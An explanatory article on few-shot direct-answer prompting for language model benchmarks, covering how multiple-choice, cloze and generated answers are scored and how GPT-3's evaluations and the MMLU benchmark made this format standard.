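# Few-shot direct-answer prompting: how GPT-3 and MMLU set the default for language model benchmarks

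## What is few-shot direct-answer prompting, and how is it scored?

Few-shot direct-answer prompting is a way to test language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A tester writes a prompt that contains a few solved examples and then a new question. The model has to answer with a letter, a word, a short phrase or a number, without writing out any working first. Researchers use the method to run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and they usually report the share of questions the model gets right. It became the normal way to run a benchmark after 2020, when OpenAI tested its model GPT-3 largely this way, and remained so for several years.

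A language model cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To produce text, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that a tester can therefore either look at the probabilities the model gives to some candidate answers, or let the model write an answer and compare it with the known one.

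A base model has learned only to predict the next token over a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests or hold a conversation. Chat models are the most common kind, and the conversations they are trained on use a set of special markers, called a chat template, to separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

A shot is a solved example in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used "few-shot" for a prompt with several examples, "one-shot" for a prompt with one, and "zero-shot" for a prompt with an instruction and no examples. A k-shot prompt has k examples. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so whatever the model picks up from the examples doesn't carry over to other prompts. Fine-tuning, the older practice,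 does change the weights, typically with thousands of labelled examples for each task.

A direct answer comes immediately after the question. The alternative is a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer.

### One question in three prompts

Here is a complete two-shot prompt in the multiple-choice format, which prints the options with letters:

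```
Question: A film starts at 7:50 and lasts 95 minutes. When does it end?
A. 8:45
B. 9:05
C. 9:25
D. 9:45
Answer: C

Question: Pens cost 2 dollars for a pack of 3. How much do 12 pens cost?
A. 8 dollars
B. 12 dollars
C. 18 dollars
D. 24 dollars
Answer: A

Question: A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:10. How long is the trip?
A. 70 minutes
B. 90 minutes
C. 110 minutes
D. 130 minutes
Answer:
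```

The prompt breaks off after the last "Answer:", and the right continuation is the letter B. The cloze format, named after fill-in-the-blank exercises, leaves the options out:

```
Question: A film starts at 7:50 and lasts 95 minutes. When does it end?
Answer: 9:25

Question: Pens cost 2 dollars for a pack of 3. How much do 12 pens cost?
Answer: 8 dollars

Question: A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:10. How long is the trip?
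Answer:
```

The four options still exist, but only in the tester's software, which tries each of them in turn as a continuation. For contrast, this is a prompt that asks for a chain of thought by example:

```
Question: A film starts at 7:50 and lasts 95 minutes. When does it end?
A. 8:45
B. 9:05
C. 9:25
D. 9:45
Answer: One hour after 7:50 is 8:50. Another 35 minutes makes 9:25.
The answer is C.
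```

Question: Pens cost 2 dollars for a pack of 3. How much do 12 pens cost?
A. 8 dollars
B. 12 dollars
C. 18 dollars
D. 24 dollars
Answer: 12 pens are 4 packs. 4 packs at 2 dollars each cost 8 dollars.
The answer is A.

Question: A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:10. How long is the trip?
A. 70 minutes
B. 90 minutes
C. 110 minutes
D. 130 minutes
Answer:
```

All three prompts end with the same line, so only the solved examples (and whether options are listed) indicate what sort of text should follow.

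In the multiple-choice format, a model can compare the options, but it also has to match the right text to the right letter, and some weaker models just favour one letter. In the cloze format, the software scores each option separately, so the order of the options cannot matter, but the format cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

A model's scores in the multiple-choice and cloze formats can differ greatly, and either can be higher. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running benchmarks, tested fifteen base models in both formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, Llama 3 70B got 93.7% right in the multiple-choice format and 69.0% in the cloze format. Falcon-7B, a weaker model, got 27.2% in multiple-choice, barely above guessing, and 49.7% in cloze.

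Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe a "hybrid" method that lists the lettered options in the prompt but scores the answer texts. They maintain a widely used evaluation harness, which is shared software that runs many benchmarks on many models with preset prompts and scoring rules. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, Mistral-7B with no examples in the prompt scored 48.3% under the hybrid method and 58.6% when the software compared letters instead.

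### Comparing the letters

All the scoring procedures address one difficulty, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. People can word the same answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings agree are language models themselves. A closed list of options avoids this problem because a program can check the result mechanically.

In the multiple-choice format the usual procedure is short. The software feeds the prompt to the model once, looks up the next-token probabilities of the option letters, and counts the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) writes the rule as

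$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t \in \{A, B, C, D\}} P(t \mid S)$$

where S is the whole prompt, up to and including the final "Answer:".

The winning letter need not be the most probable token overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the word "The" a probability of 0.30 after the train question, B 0.21, C 0.12, A 0.05 and D 0.04. The rule records B and marks the question as correct, although the model would most likely have begun a sentence if it were generating freely. Hugging Face makes the same point with a model whose top token is the unrelated word "Zygote", and notes that solved examples in the prompt make such outputs less likely. A model can therefore get credit for a question even if it would not have kept to the answer format. How much of a flaw this is depends on whether the tester wants to measure how well the model can tell the right option from the wrong ones or what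 it would actually write.

Scores under this rule can also depend on whether the software looks up the answer letter with or without a space in front of it, since many models store the two as different tokens. *Mind the Gap* compares the two choices on fifteen models. On MMLU with no shots, the token that includes the space gave every model a higher score, though for two of them the difference was within statistical noise. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 61.47% to 63.93%. The choice of token also determined whether Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first. The largest shift, over 11%, was for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models pick the best ending for a passage.

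### Comparing the answer texts

The cloze format has no letters to compare, so the software has to score whole answers, which may run to several tokens. It does this with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text following the prompt. For an answer a made of tokens a₁ to aₘ, after a question prompt q,

$$\ln P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

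To score an answer, the software adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the combined text through the model once. This produces a next-token distribution at every position, which gives the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The software adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, repeats the process for each of the other answers, and picks the answer with the highest total. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities, but avoids extremely small numbers. The totals are zero or negative, and a total closer to zero means a more probable answer.

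Every additional token can only lower the total, or at best leave it unchanged. Raw log-likelihood therefore tends to favour short answers, whatever the question. Testers have tried several corrections, and four scoring rules are in common use:

- Raw log-likelihood: $\ln P(a \mid q)$
- Division by tokens: $\ln P(a \mid q) \, / \, \text{number of tokens in } a$
- Division by characters: $\ln P(a \mid q) \, / \, \text{number of characters in } a$
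- Division by the unconditional probability: $\ln \dfrac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)}$, where u is a bare "Answer:" with no question before it

Taking the logarithm turns the division in the last rule into a subtraction, ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | u). The result measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer compared with its probability without the question. Researchers often call this pointwise mutual information, or PMI.

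An example with invented numbers shows how the rules can produce different results. Answer X has 5 characters and one token, with a log-likelihood of −2.3. Answer Y has 20 characters and four tokens, with a total log-likelihood of −4.0. When the prompt is only "Answer:", X has a log-likelihood of −2.0 and Y has −9.0.

| Rule (all numbers invented) | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | −2.3 | −4.0 | X |
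| Divided by tokens | −2.3 | −1.0 | Y |
| Divided by characters | −0.46 | −0.20 | Y |
| Divided by unconditional probability | −0.3 | +5.0 | Y |

X has a raw probability of about 10% and Y about 2%, so X ranks higher. But Y's tokens are more probable on average, and its total is lower only because it is longer. The last row shows that the question makes X slightly less probable than it was without any question, and makes Y about 150 times more probable.

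Researchers disagree about whether to correct for an answer's length in tokens or in characters. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a technical note from the research group behind the harness, objects to counting tokens because models split text differently, so two models could assign identical probabilities to every string and still receive different scores. The harness therefore reports one accuracy figure from raw log-likelihoods and another from log-likelihoods divided by length in bytes, which for plain English text is the same as length in characters. Gu and colleagues reply that the scores only have to rank the answers within one model, and that counting characters favors "yes" over "no" because it is a letter longer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this effect raised the accuracy of the small model Pythia-1B from 56.6% to 61.1%. Their reply doesn't fully answer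 the objection, since the way a model splits the answers can still change which one ranks first. In practice, the two kinds of length correction usually give similar results.

Dividing by the unconditional probability addresses a different concern, that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give the example of a question about what a person should use to get fully under water, with the options "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". A model might spread its probability over "bath", "bathtub" and other near-synonyms that aren't among the options. "Whirlpool bath" could then fall below "puddle" even though the model gives baths in general far more probability than puddles. Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this competition makes models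 look worse than they are, and they recommended the PMI rule as a remedy.

Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition between wordings could change a model's answer. They subtracted the total probability of the listed options from 1 to get the probability given to everything else. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, redistributing it could not change which option wins. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the top choice would stay the same. Printing the options in the prompt and adding even one solved example shrinks the remainder sharply. For instruction-tuned models with two examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of predictions on any of the three datasets they used.

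But a smaller remainder did not reliably improve accuracy. Two base models, OPT 30B and the GPT-3 version called curie, became less accurate when the prompt listed the options. The PMI rule improved accuracy when the prompt omitted the options, but generally reduced it for models that did better with the options listed. The rule looks more like a fix for the cloze format than a better scoring method in general, and it requires an extra run of the model to compute the unconditional probability.

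Nor does any one rule win on every cloze benchmark. Gu and colleagues averaged the accuracy of their fifteen base models under each of them:

| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | Per character | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 |

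Compared with raw scoring, the unconditional rule raises the score by 21 points on OpenBookQA and lowers it by almost 13 on PIQA. Gu and colleagues suggest that it suits benchmarks whose answers contain unusual words or phrases, which a model would rarely produce unprompted. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues had already divided by the number of tokens on most tasks and switched to the unconditional rule on three datasets where it did better on development data. A cloze score is therefore hard to interpret if the scoring rule isn't reported, even when the benchmark, model and number of shots are known.

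### Generating text and checking it

Some benchmarks have no list of options. Biderman and colleagues also point out that many commercial services return only text, without the probabilities that both procedures above require. In these cases, the tester lets the model write an answer. The software generates tokens until it reaches a stopping point, often a line break, then cleans up the result and compares it with one or more accepted answers.

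Exact match is the strict way to compare. The output counts as right only if it equals an accepted answer, usually after small adjustments such as converting to lowercase and removing punctuation. If the accepted answer to the train question is "90 minutes" and a model writes "about 90 minutes", the output scores zero.

Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual measure, F1, combines precision (the share of the output's words that appear in the accepted answer) with recall (the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the output):

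$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For "about 90 minutes", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. F1 can be misleadingly lenient, since "80 minutes" would still earn 0.5 despite being wrong.

Generation also works for multiple-choice questions, where the model is expected to write the letter of the correct answer. A model that writes "Zygote" instead of a letter gets no credit, even if it ranks the correct letter above the other three. If the model writes more than the letter, the software has to find the answer in the output, usually with a search pattern, and a pattern that fits one model's phrasing may miss another's. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the outputs, a reader cannot tell wrong answers from right ones in an unexpected form.

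Hugging Face ran three implementations of MMLU on the same models, all with five shots and slightly different prompt wording. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% when the software compared the probabilities of the answer letters, 63.7% when the model had to generate the letter, and 48.8% when the software compared the likelihood of each complete option, letter and text together. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored highest with the third method, at 26.2%, 25.6% and 33.3% respectively. The first two methods therefore give similar scores once a model reliably follows the format, but scoring the full text of the options is a different test.

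### Three separate choices

These procedures do not require a set number of examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt can have five shots or none. A tester can still use letter probabilities when the model reasons, because the software can let the model write its reasoning first and then compare the probabilities of the answer letters.

*Mind the Gap* varies some of these settings but keeps the letter comparison. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.93% with no shots, 65.78% with five, and 70.11% with a chain of thought. But Gu and colleagues tried several chain-of-thought prompts on MMLU and found that they tended to slightly lower the scores of base models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and raise those of instruction-tuned models. Differences between the prompts may explain the conflict.

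The number of shots, the scoring rule and whether the model reasons before answering are three separate choices. After 2020, it became standard to give the model a few solved examples, have it answer without reasoning first, and score it using either probabilities or a short answer string.

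## Where did GPT-3's test format come from?

Most of the format was older than GPT-3. OpenAI took nearly all the test questions from existing datasets, which other researchers had made for systems that learn from thousands of labelled examples. Training and scoring such a system only requires something to compare with its output, so the datasets tend to store a short string or a label for each question, and nothing about how to reach the answer.

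### Datasets for trained systems

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,956 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by a Second World War campaign in the Aegean, and the stored answer is "The Guns of Navarone". They then gathered web pages and Wikipedia articles that contained the answers. The task was reading comprehension, in which a system was given a question and some documents and had to find the answer in the documents.

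TriviaQA defined a correct answer as a string of text that occurs in the documents. Its best baseline, a neural network called BiDAF, predicted where in a document the answer starts and ends, so it could not give an explanation. The paper scored it with exact match and F1. In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for these any alternative name listed by Wikipedia also counted. On the Wikipedia version of the task, which has 61,888 training questions, BiDAF got an exact match on 40% of test questions, compared with 79.7% for a person. The answers to the test questions are private, so researchers submit their predictions to an online leaderboard.

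SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tasks with one overall score. It replaced GLUE, a similar collection on which the best system had overtaken non-expert humans (88.4 against 87.1) little more than a year after GLUE's release. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals, and kept those that were hard for existing systems but easy for most college-educated English speakers. They also required public training data and an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgement, which ruled out some tasks where a system writes longer text. They preferred simple output formats so that researchers would have no reason to build a complicated model for one task.

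| Task | What the system decides | Answer | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a question about a passage | Yes or no | 9,427 |
| CB | Whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | One of three labels | 250 |
| COPA | Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect of another | 1 or 2 | 400 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question are correct | True or false for each | 5,100 |
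| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a sentence about a news story | A name | 101,000 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | One of two labels | 2,500 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | True or false | 6,000 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun | True or false | 554 |

Most tasks use accuracy. CB and the two reading tasks, MultiRC and ReCoRD, have two metrics each, which are averaged to give the task's score. The overall score is the average of all eight task scores, weighted equally. Users can submit any kind of system to the leaderboard, but the test labels are private and each user is limited to two submissions a day and six a month.

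The main baseline was BERT, a Google model that turns a text into numerical representations instead of continuing it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, usually with a small classifier on top to convert the representation into a label. BERT scored 69.0 overall, compared with 47.1 for always giving the most common answer and an estimated 89.8 for humans. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of broad benchmarks, researchers came to treat this kind of score as a general marker of progress in language processing. Reporting such a score for GPT-3 let OpenAI compare it directly with BERT and its successors.

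### GPT-2 and T5

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had already learned tasks from examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced it, argued that researchers could not go on creating labelled datasets at the scale that general language ability might require. To get a translation, OpenAI gave GPT-2 English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence followed only by an equals sign. OpenAI took the first sentence that GPT-2 produced as its translation. For factual questions, OpenAI began the prompt with sample questions and answers to show GPT-2 that the dataset called for short answers.

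GPT-2 got only about 4% of the answers right on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The GPT-2 paper called its results zero-shot because nobody had trained the model on the tasks, even though some of the prompts included examples. Brown and colleagues found this use of the term confusing, and the GPT-3 paper distinguished between zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot partly to clear up the confusion.

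The other precedent came from Google. Systems for general factual questions normally searched a collection of documents and then read what they found. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, left the documents out. They fine-tuned T5, a model that takes text as input and produces text as output, to produce the literal answer string from only the question and a short prefix naming the task. They called this closed-book question answering, by analogy with an exam. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions (another set of search queries), and accuracy on all three rose with model size. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, got 50.1% on TriviaQA's private test set, or 60.5% after extra training on filling in missing names and dates.

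Exact-match scoring suited systems that copied answers out of a document, but T5 generated its own. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 Natural Questions answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were really wrong. Twenty were correct answers in different words, such as "April 15th" for "April 15", and another 20 were correct answers missing from the answer key. The remaining 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. Correcting for all this raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8. OpenAI used the same three datasets for GPT-3 a few months later, so its scores on them are probably too low as well.

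### The procedure

GPT-3 combined the two precedents. It answered T5's closed-book questions, along with many other tasks, from examples in the prompt as GPT-2 had done, and with no fine-tuning. With 175 billion parameters, it was over 100 times the size of GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it as follows:

1. For each test question, they drew K solved examples at random from the task's training set and placed them before the question, separated by one or two line breaks. A few datasets had no training set, so they drew the examples from the development set, or, for the original Winograd pronoun test, from the test questions themselves. Some tasks also had a written instruction.
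2. K could be any number that fitted into GPT-3's context window, the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. This usually meant 10 to 100 examples. More examples tended to help, but not always, so where a dataset had separate development and test sets they tried a few values of K on the first and used the best one on the second.
3. For multiple-choice tasks, they used the cloze format, so each example consisted of a question and its correct answer. For two-way classification they replaced labels such as 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "False" and "True".
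4. For open answers, GPT-3 generated text by beam search, which keeps several partial answers going at once (here four) and extends the most probable ones. The settings came from T5. They scored the output with whatever metric was standard for the dataset, such as exact match or F1.
5. They reported results on the test set if it was public. GPT-3 was often too large to run on the servers that hold private test sets, so they usually reported development results instead. They did manage to submit few-shot results for SuperGLUE, TriviaQA and PIQA.

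K, the number of examples in the prompt, was 64 for the three closed-book datasets, 20 for HellaSwag, 100 for OpenBookQA and only 5 for QuAC, whose passages are long. Because K was sometimes chosen using development data, some few-shot scores depended on more labelled examples than the prompt contained. The effect is probably small compared with fine-tuning, since K is a single number, but it makes "a few examples" slightly misleading.

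### Why the examples had no reasoning

An appendix to the GPT-3 paper shows a formatted example for every task and states that all the text comes from the original datasets. The solved examples in a prompt were therefore questions and answers from those datasets. In the TriviaQA example, a question about who painted *Nude Descending a Staircase* is followed by "A:", and the accepted completions are variants of Marcel Duchamp's name, including his pseudonym "R. Mutt". In the WiC example, two sentences containing the word "outfitter" come before the answer "no".

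Some answers take a little working out. In an example from DROP, a reading test that involves numbers, the passage describes a missionary who travelled to New France in 1625 and was back in France from 1629. The question is how many years he stayed before going back. The completion is "4", without the subtraction, because DROP includes only the result.

OpenAI reworded some tasks so that the right answer would be a natural continuation of the prompt. In SuperGLUE, a COPA item gives the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass", asks for the cause, lists two alternatives and has the label 1. For GPT-3, the prompt was the premise followed by "because", and the software compared "the sun was rising" with "the grass was cut" as continuations. This made better use of a model trained to continue text, but the label still contained no reasoning.

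The datasets cannot explain the whole pattern, though. OpenAI wrote its own arithmetic questions for GPT-3, and could have included working in the examples. It used bare results there too. Put together from two of the paper's own questions, a one-shot multiplication prompt looks like this:

```
Q: What is 24 times 42?
A: 1008

Q: What is 95 times 45?
A:
```

To multiply 95 by 45, a person would probably work out 95 × 40 = 3800 and 95 × 5 = 475, then add them. GPT-3 had to begin its answer with the first digits of 4275. The format did have practical advantages, since a program could check the answers and short answers left room for more examples in the context window.

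### Closed-book questions

The closed-book results were among GPT-3's best. This table shows the percentage of correct answers, with figures for earlier systems taken from Brown and colleagues. RAG is a fine-tuned system that searches 21 million documents before it answers.

| System | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 64.3 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 68.0 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
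| GPT-3, few-shot (64 examples) | 71.2 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 34.5 | 37.4 |
| T5, fine-tuned after extra training | 60.5 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with documents | 68.0 | 44.5 | 45.5 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both fine-tuned versions of T5 with no examples, and with 64 examples it also beat RAG. On Natural Questions, it stayed behind all three. Examples helped far more on WebQuestions, where the score nearly tripled, than on TriviaQA, where it rose by 7 points. Sixty-four examples contain few of the facts needed to answer other questions, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text. If so, the examples mainly showed GPT-3 how to phrase an answer, and its zero-shot score of 14.4% is far below the share of questions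 it had learned enough to answer. Phrasing may have mattered less on TriviaQA, which has long lists of accepted names.

GPT-3 may also have seen test questions in its training text, much of which came from the web. OpenAI tried to remove any overlap before training, but a bug left some in. Brown and colleagues then rescored each benchmark without the questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. This removed more than half the questions from a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. They marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk because those scores might be too high, and found no evidence of a problem with TriviaQA.

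### SuperGLUE

For SuperGLUE, OpenAI used 32 examples per task. GPT-3 scored 71.8, slightly above the 69.0 of the larger version of BERT that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned, and far below the 89.0 of the best fine-tuned system. The average hides large differences between tasks (CB and the tasks below it in this table show one of their two metrics where they have two):

| Task | GPT-3, 32 examples | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned |
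|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| CB (accuracy) | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 75.4 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 91.1 | 72.0 | 93.3 |

GPT-3 came close to the best system on COPA and ReCoRD, where the answer is a likely continuation of a text. On WiC it did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings of the task without much success. They noticed that GPT-3 was generally weak on tasks that compare two sentences. They suggested, but did not test, that this could be because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, whereas BERT can use the words on both sides of a position.

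OpenAI gave GPT-3 at most 32 examples for any one question, but a full run of the benchmark used many more labelled examples because, for six of the eight tasks, OpenAI drew a new set for every test question. Fine-tuned systems could use the full training sets, which had about 125,000 examples across the eight tasks.

### Arithmetic

OpenAI made ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 questions each, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored:

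| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Sums with three one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

GPT-3 does not seem to have memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the model's mistakes were also ones people make, such as failing to carry a 1. The ability was new at this size. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and scored below 10% on every other arithmetic task.

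GPT-3 did worse on the sums in the last row of the table than on multiplying two-digit numbers, even though the numbers in these sums are tiny. In both tasks, the answer depends on an intermediate result, and the format gave GPT-3 nowhere to write one down. The scores therefore measure whether GPT-3 could do the whole calculation at once, not how well it would have done with written steps.

### Why few-shot became the headline

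In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues wrote that one-shot, or sometimes even zero-shot, scores seemed fairer to compare with human performance than few-shot scores. When people hire online workers for a task, they often explain it and show one example, and someone who takes a quiz doesn't first read 64 other questions with their answers. Zero-shot prompts can be unfairly hard, though, since even a person may not be able to guess what form the answer should take.

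They gave few-shot results the most prominence because many came close to the scores of fine-tuned systems, which held the records. OpenAI wanted to show that a model could approach those scores without training on each task. The few-shot results were also the strongest argument for large models. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but made the smallest model worse.

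OpenAI also submitted only few-shot results to the leaderboards' private test servers, so other researchers could compare these scores most directly with their own. But more examples did not always produce a better score. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-3 scored 51.4% with no examples, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with 50.

### How people received the results

Some readers thought the few-shot scores were poor. Just after the paper came out in May 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called GPT-3 just a bigger GPT-2 and complained in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that it "doesn't even do that well at SuperGLUE". The blogger compared using the model without fine-tuning to making it work with its dominant hand tied behind its back. The complaint is fair if the aim is a high SuperGLUE score, since GPT-3 finished 17 points behind a fine-tuned system based on T5, which had about a sixteenth as many parameters.

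In GPT-3's defence, it had no training on any of the tasks, while the systems above it had been tuned for each one. Nostalgebraist later accepted that the comparison was uneven, since GPT-3 used less labelled data and one copy of the model could do every task, but pointed out that many of SuperGLUE's training sets are tiny. CB, COPA and WSC have 250, 400 and 554 training examples. Small training sets alone don't show which method was better, because GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned BERT by more than 15 points on COPA and WSC but lost to it by 8 points on CB.

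Much of the argument in the comments was about the purpose of few-shot scores. Nostalgebraist judged few-shot prompting as a practical tool, and said that spending a few days preparing labelled data would usually give better results with much less computing. One critic answered that the important question was how far few-shot performance would improve as models grew. The paper had some evidence for both views, since scores on some tasks, such as WiC, had hardly changed with model size, while arithmetic had improved abruptly in the largest model. Nostalgebraist saw arithmetic as a basic skill that had appeared late and unreliably, while another commenter called it one of the most revolutionary results of the decade.

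One reply reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap to fine-tuned systems on WiC by rewriting the prompt, without changing the model. This was a problem for both sides, because a score near chance could reflect OpenAI's choice of prompt as well as the limits of GPT-3. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 had already shown wide knowledge and a good sense of context when writing freely, and made the related objection that few-shot benchmarks were an awkward way to look for abilities that were plain to anyone who used the models.

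Iyyer taught the method in a university course in autumn 2020. *GPT-3 and the future of language modeling* (Iyyer, 2020) presented GPT-3 as an alternative to the usual practice of pre-training a model and then fine-tuning it, one that "involves simply getting rid of fine-tuning".

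## What did MMLU turn into a fixed procedure?

OpenAI chose a prompt, a number of examples and a scoring rule separately for each benchmark it used to test GPT-3. In September 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, published *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It introduced the benchmark now known as MMLU, which fixed these choices in advance.

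"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" introduced a harder test because models were catching up with people on the existing ones. The best systems had reached roughly human scores on SuperGLUE about a year after its release. They were also nearing human scores on common-sense benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which cover skills that most children have. Models had also trained on a lot of text about medicine, law and other specialised subjects, but no benchmark tested that knowledge broadly.

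### The questions

MMLU has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Some subjects appear at more than one level. Psychology, for example, is split into High School Psychology, with questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, and Professional Psychology, with practice questions for a professional exam. Other subjects include Marketing, Prehistory and Moral Disputes.

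Each subject has five development questions, which serve as the solved examples in the prompt, and at least 100 test questions. The test set has 14,079 questions across all subjects. Another 1,540 questions form a validation set for tuning settings, and there is no training set.

Online crowd workers without special training got 34.5% of the questions right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score on the real exam where it was available (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made educated guesses elsewhere, so the expert figure is rough.

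### From the prompt to a letter

An MMLU prompt starts with a sentence that names the subject. After it come up to five solved questions from that subject, and then the new question. With invented questions, it looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school geography.

Which of these countries has no coastline?
A. Peru
B. Bolivia
C. Chile
D. Ecuador
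Answer: B

[four more solved questions]

Which line of latitude runs through Kenya?
A. The Arctic Circle
B. The Tropic of Cancer
C. The Equator
D. The Antarctic Circle
Answer:
```

The most probable of the four letters counts as the model's answer. The final score is the share of all test questions that the model gets right, so subjects with more questions count for more. Biderman and colleagues note that weighting the 57 subjects equally instead changes the score by several percentage points.

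In MMLU, the solved examples are the same for everyone, so testers don't need to draw them at random or tune how many to use, the way OpenAI often did for GPT-3.

The other big difference is that the prompt includes the options. One question in ARC, the set of school science questions from the first section, asks which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands together. The options are dry palms, which is correct, and palms that are wet, oily or covered with lotion. OpenAI used the cloze format, so the prompt didn't list the four surfaces and the software scored the text of each answer. An MMLU-style prompt would list all four and ask for a letter.

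Letters make scoring simpler, since there is no need to choose a length correction. They also suit questions whose options are full sentences, because in the cloze format the length and phrasing of those sentences would affect the result. In one of MMLU's law questions, for example, a salesman ignores a warning sign and is injured by an explosive charge in a driveway, and each option combines a yes or no with a legal reason.

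The letter probabilities also show how confident the model is. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy. With no examples, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and with five examples by up to 14. When they asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 gave a probability of 97.5% to 23, but the correct answer is 46, or 23 pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions.

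### Why there was no training set and no free text

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. They argued that people mostly learn a subject by reading and listening, then take an exam that tests what they have learned. When a benchmark has a large training set, a system can instead learn the subject, or quirks of the dataset, from the benchmark's own questions.

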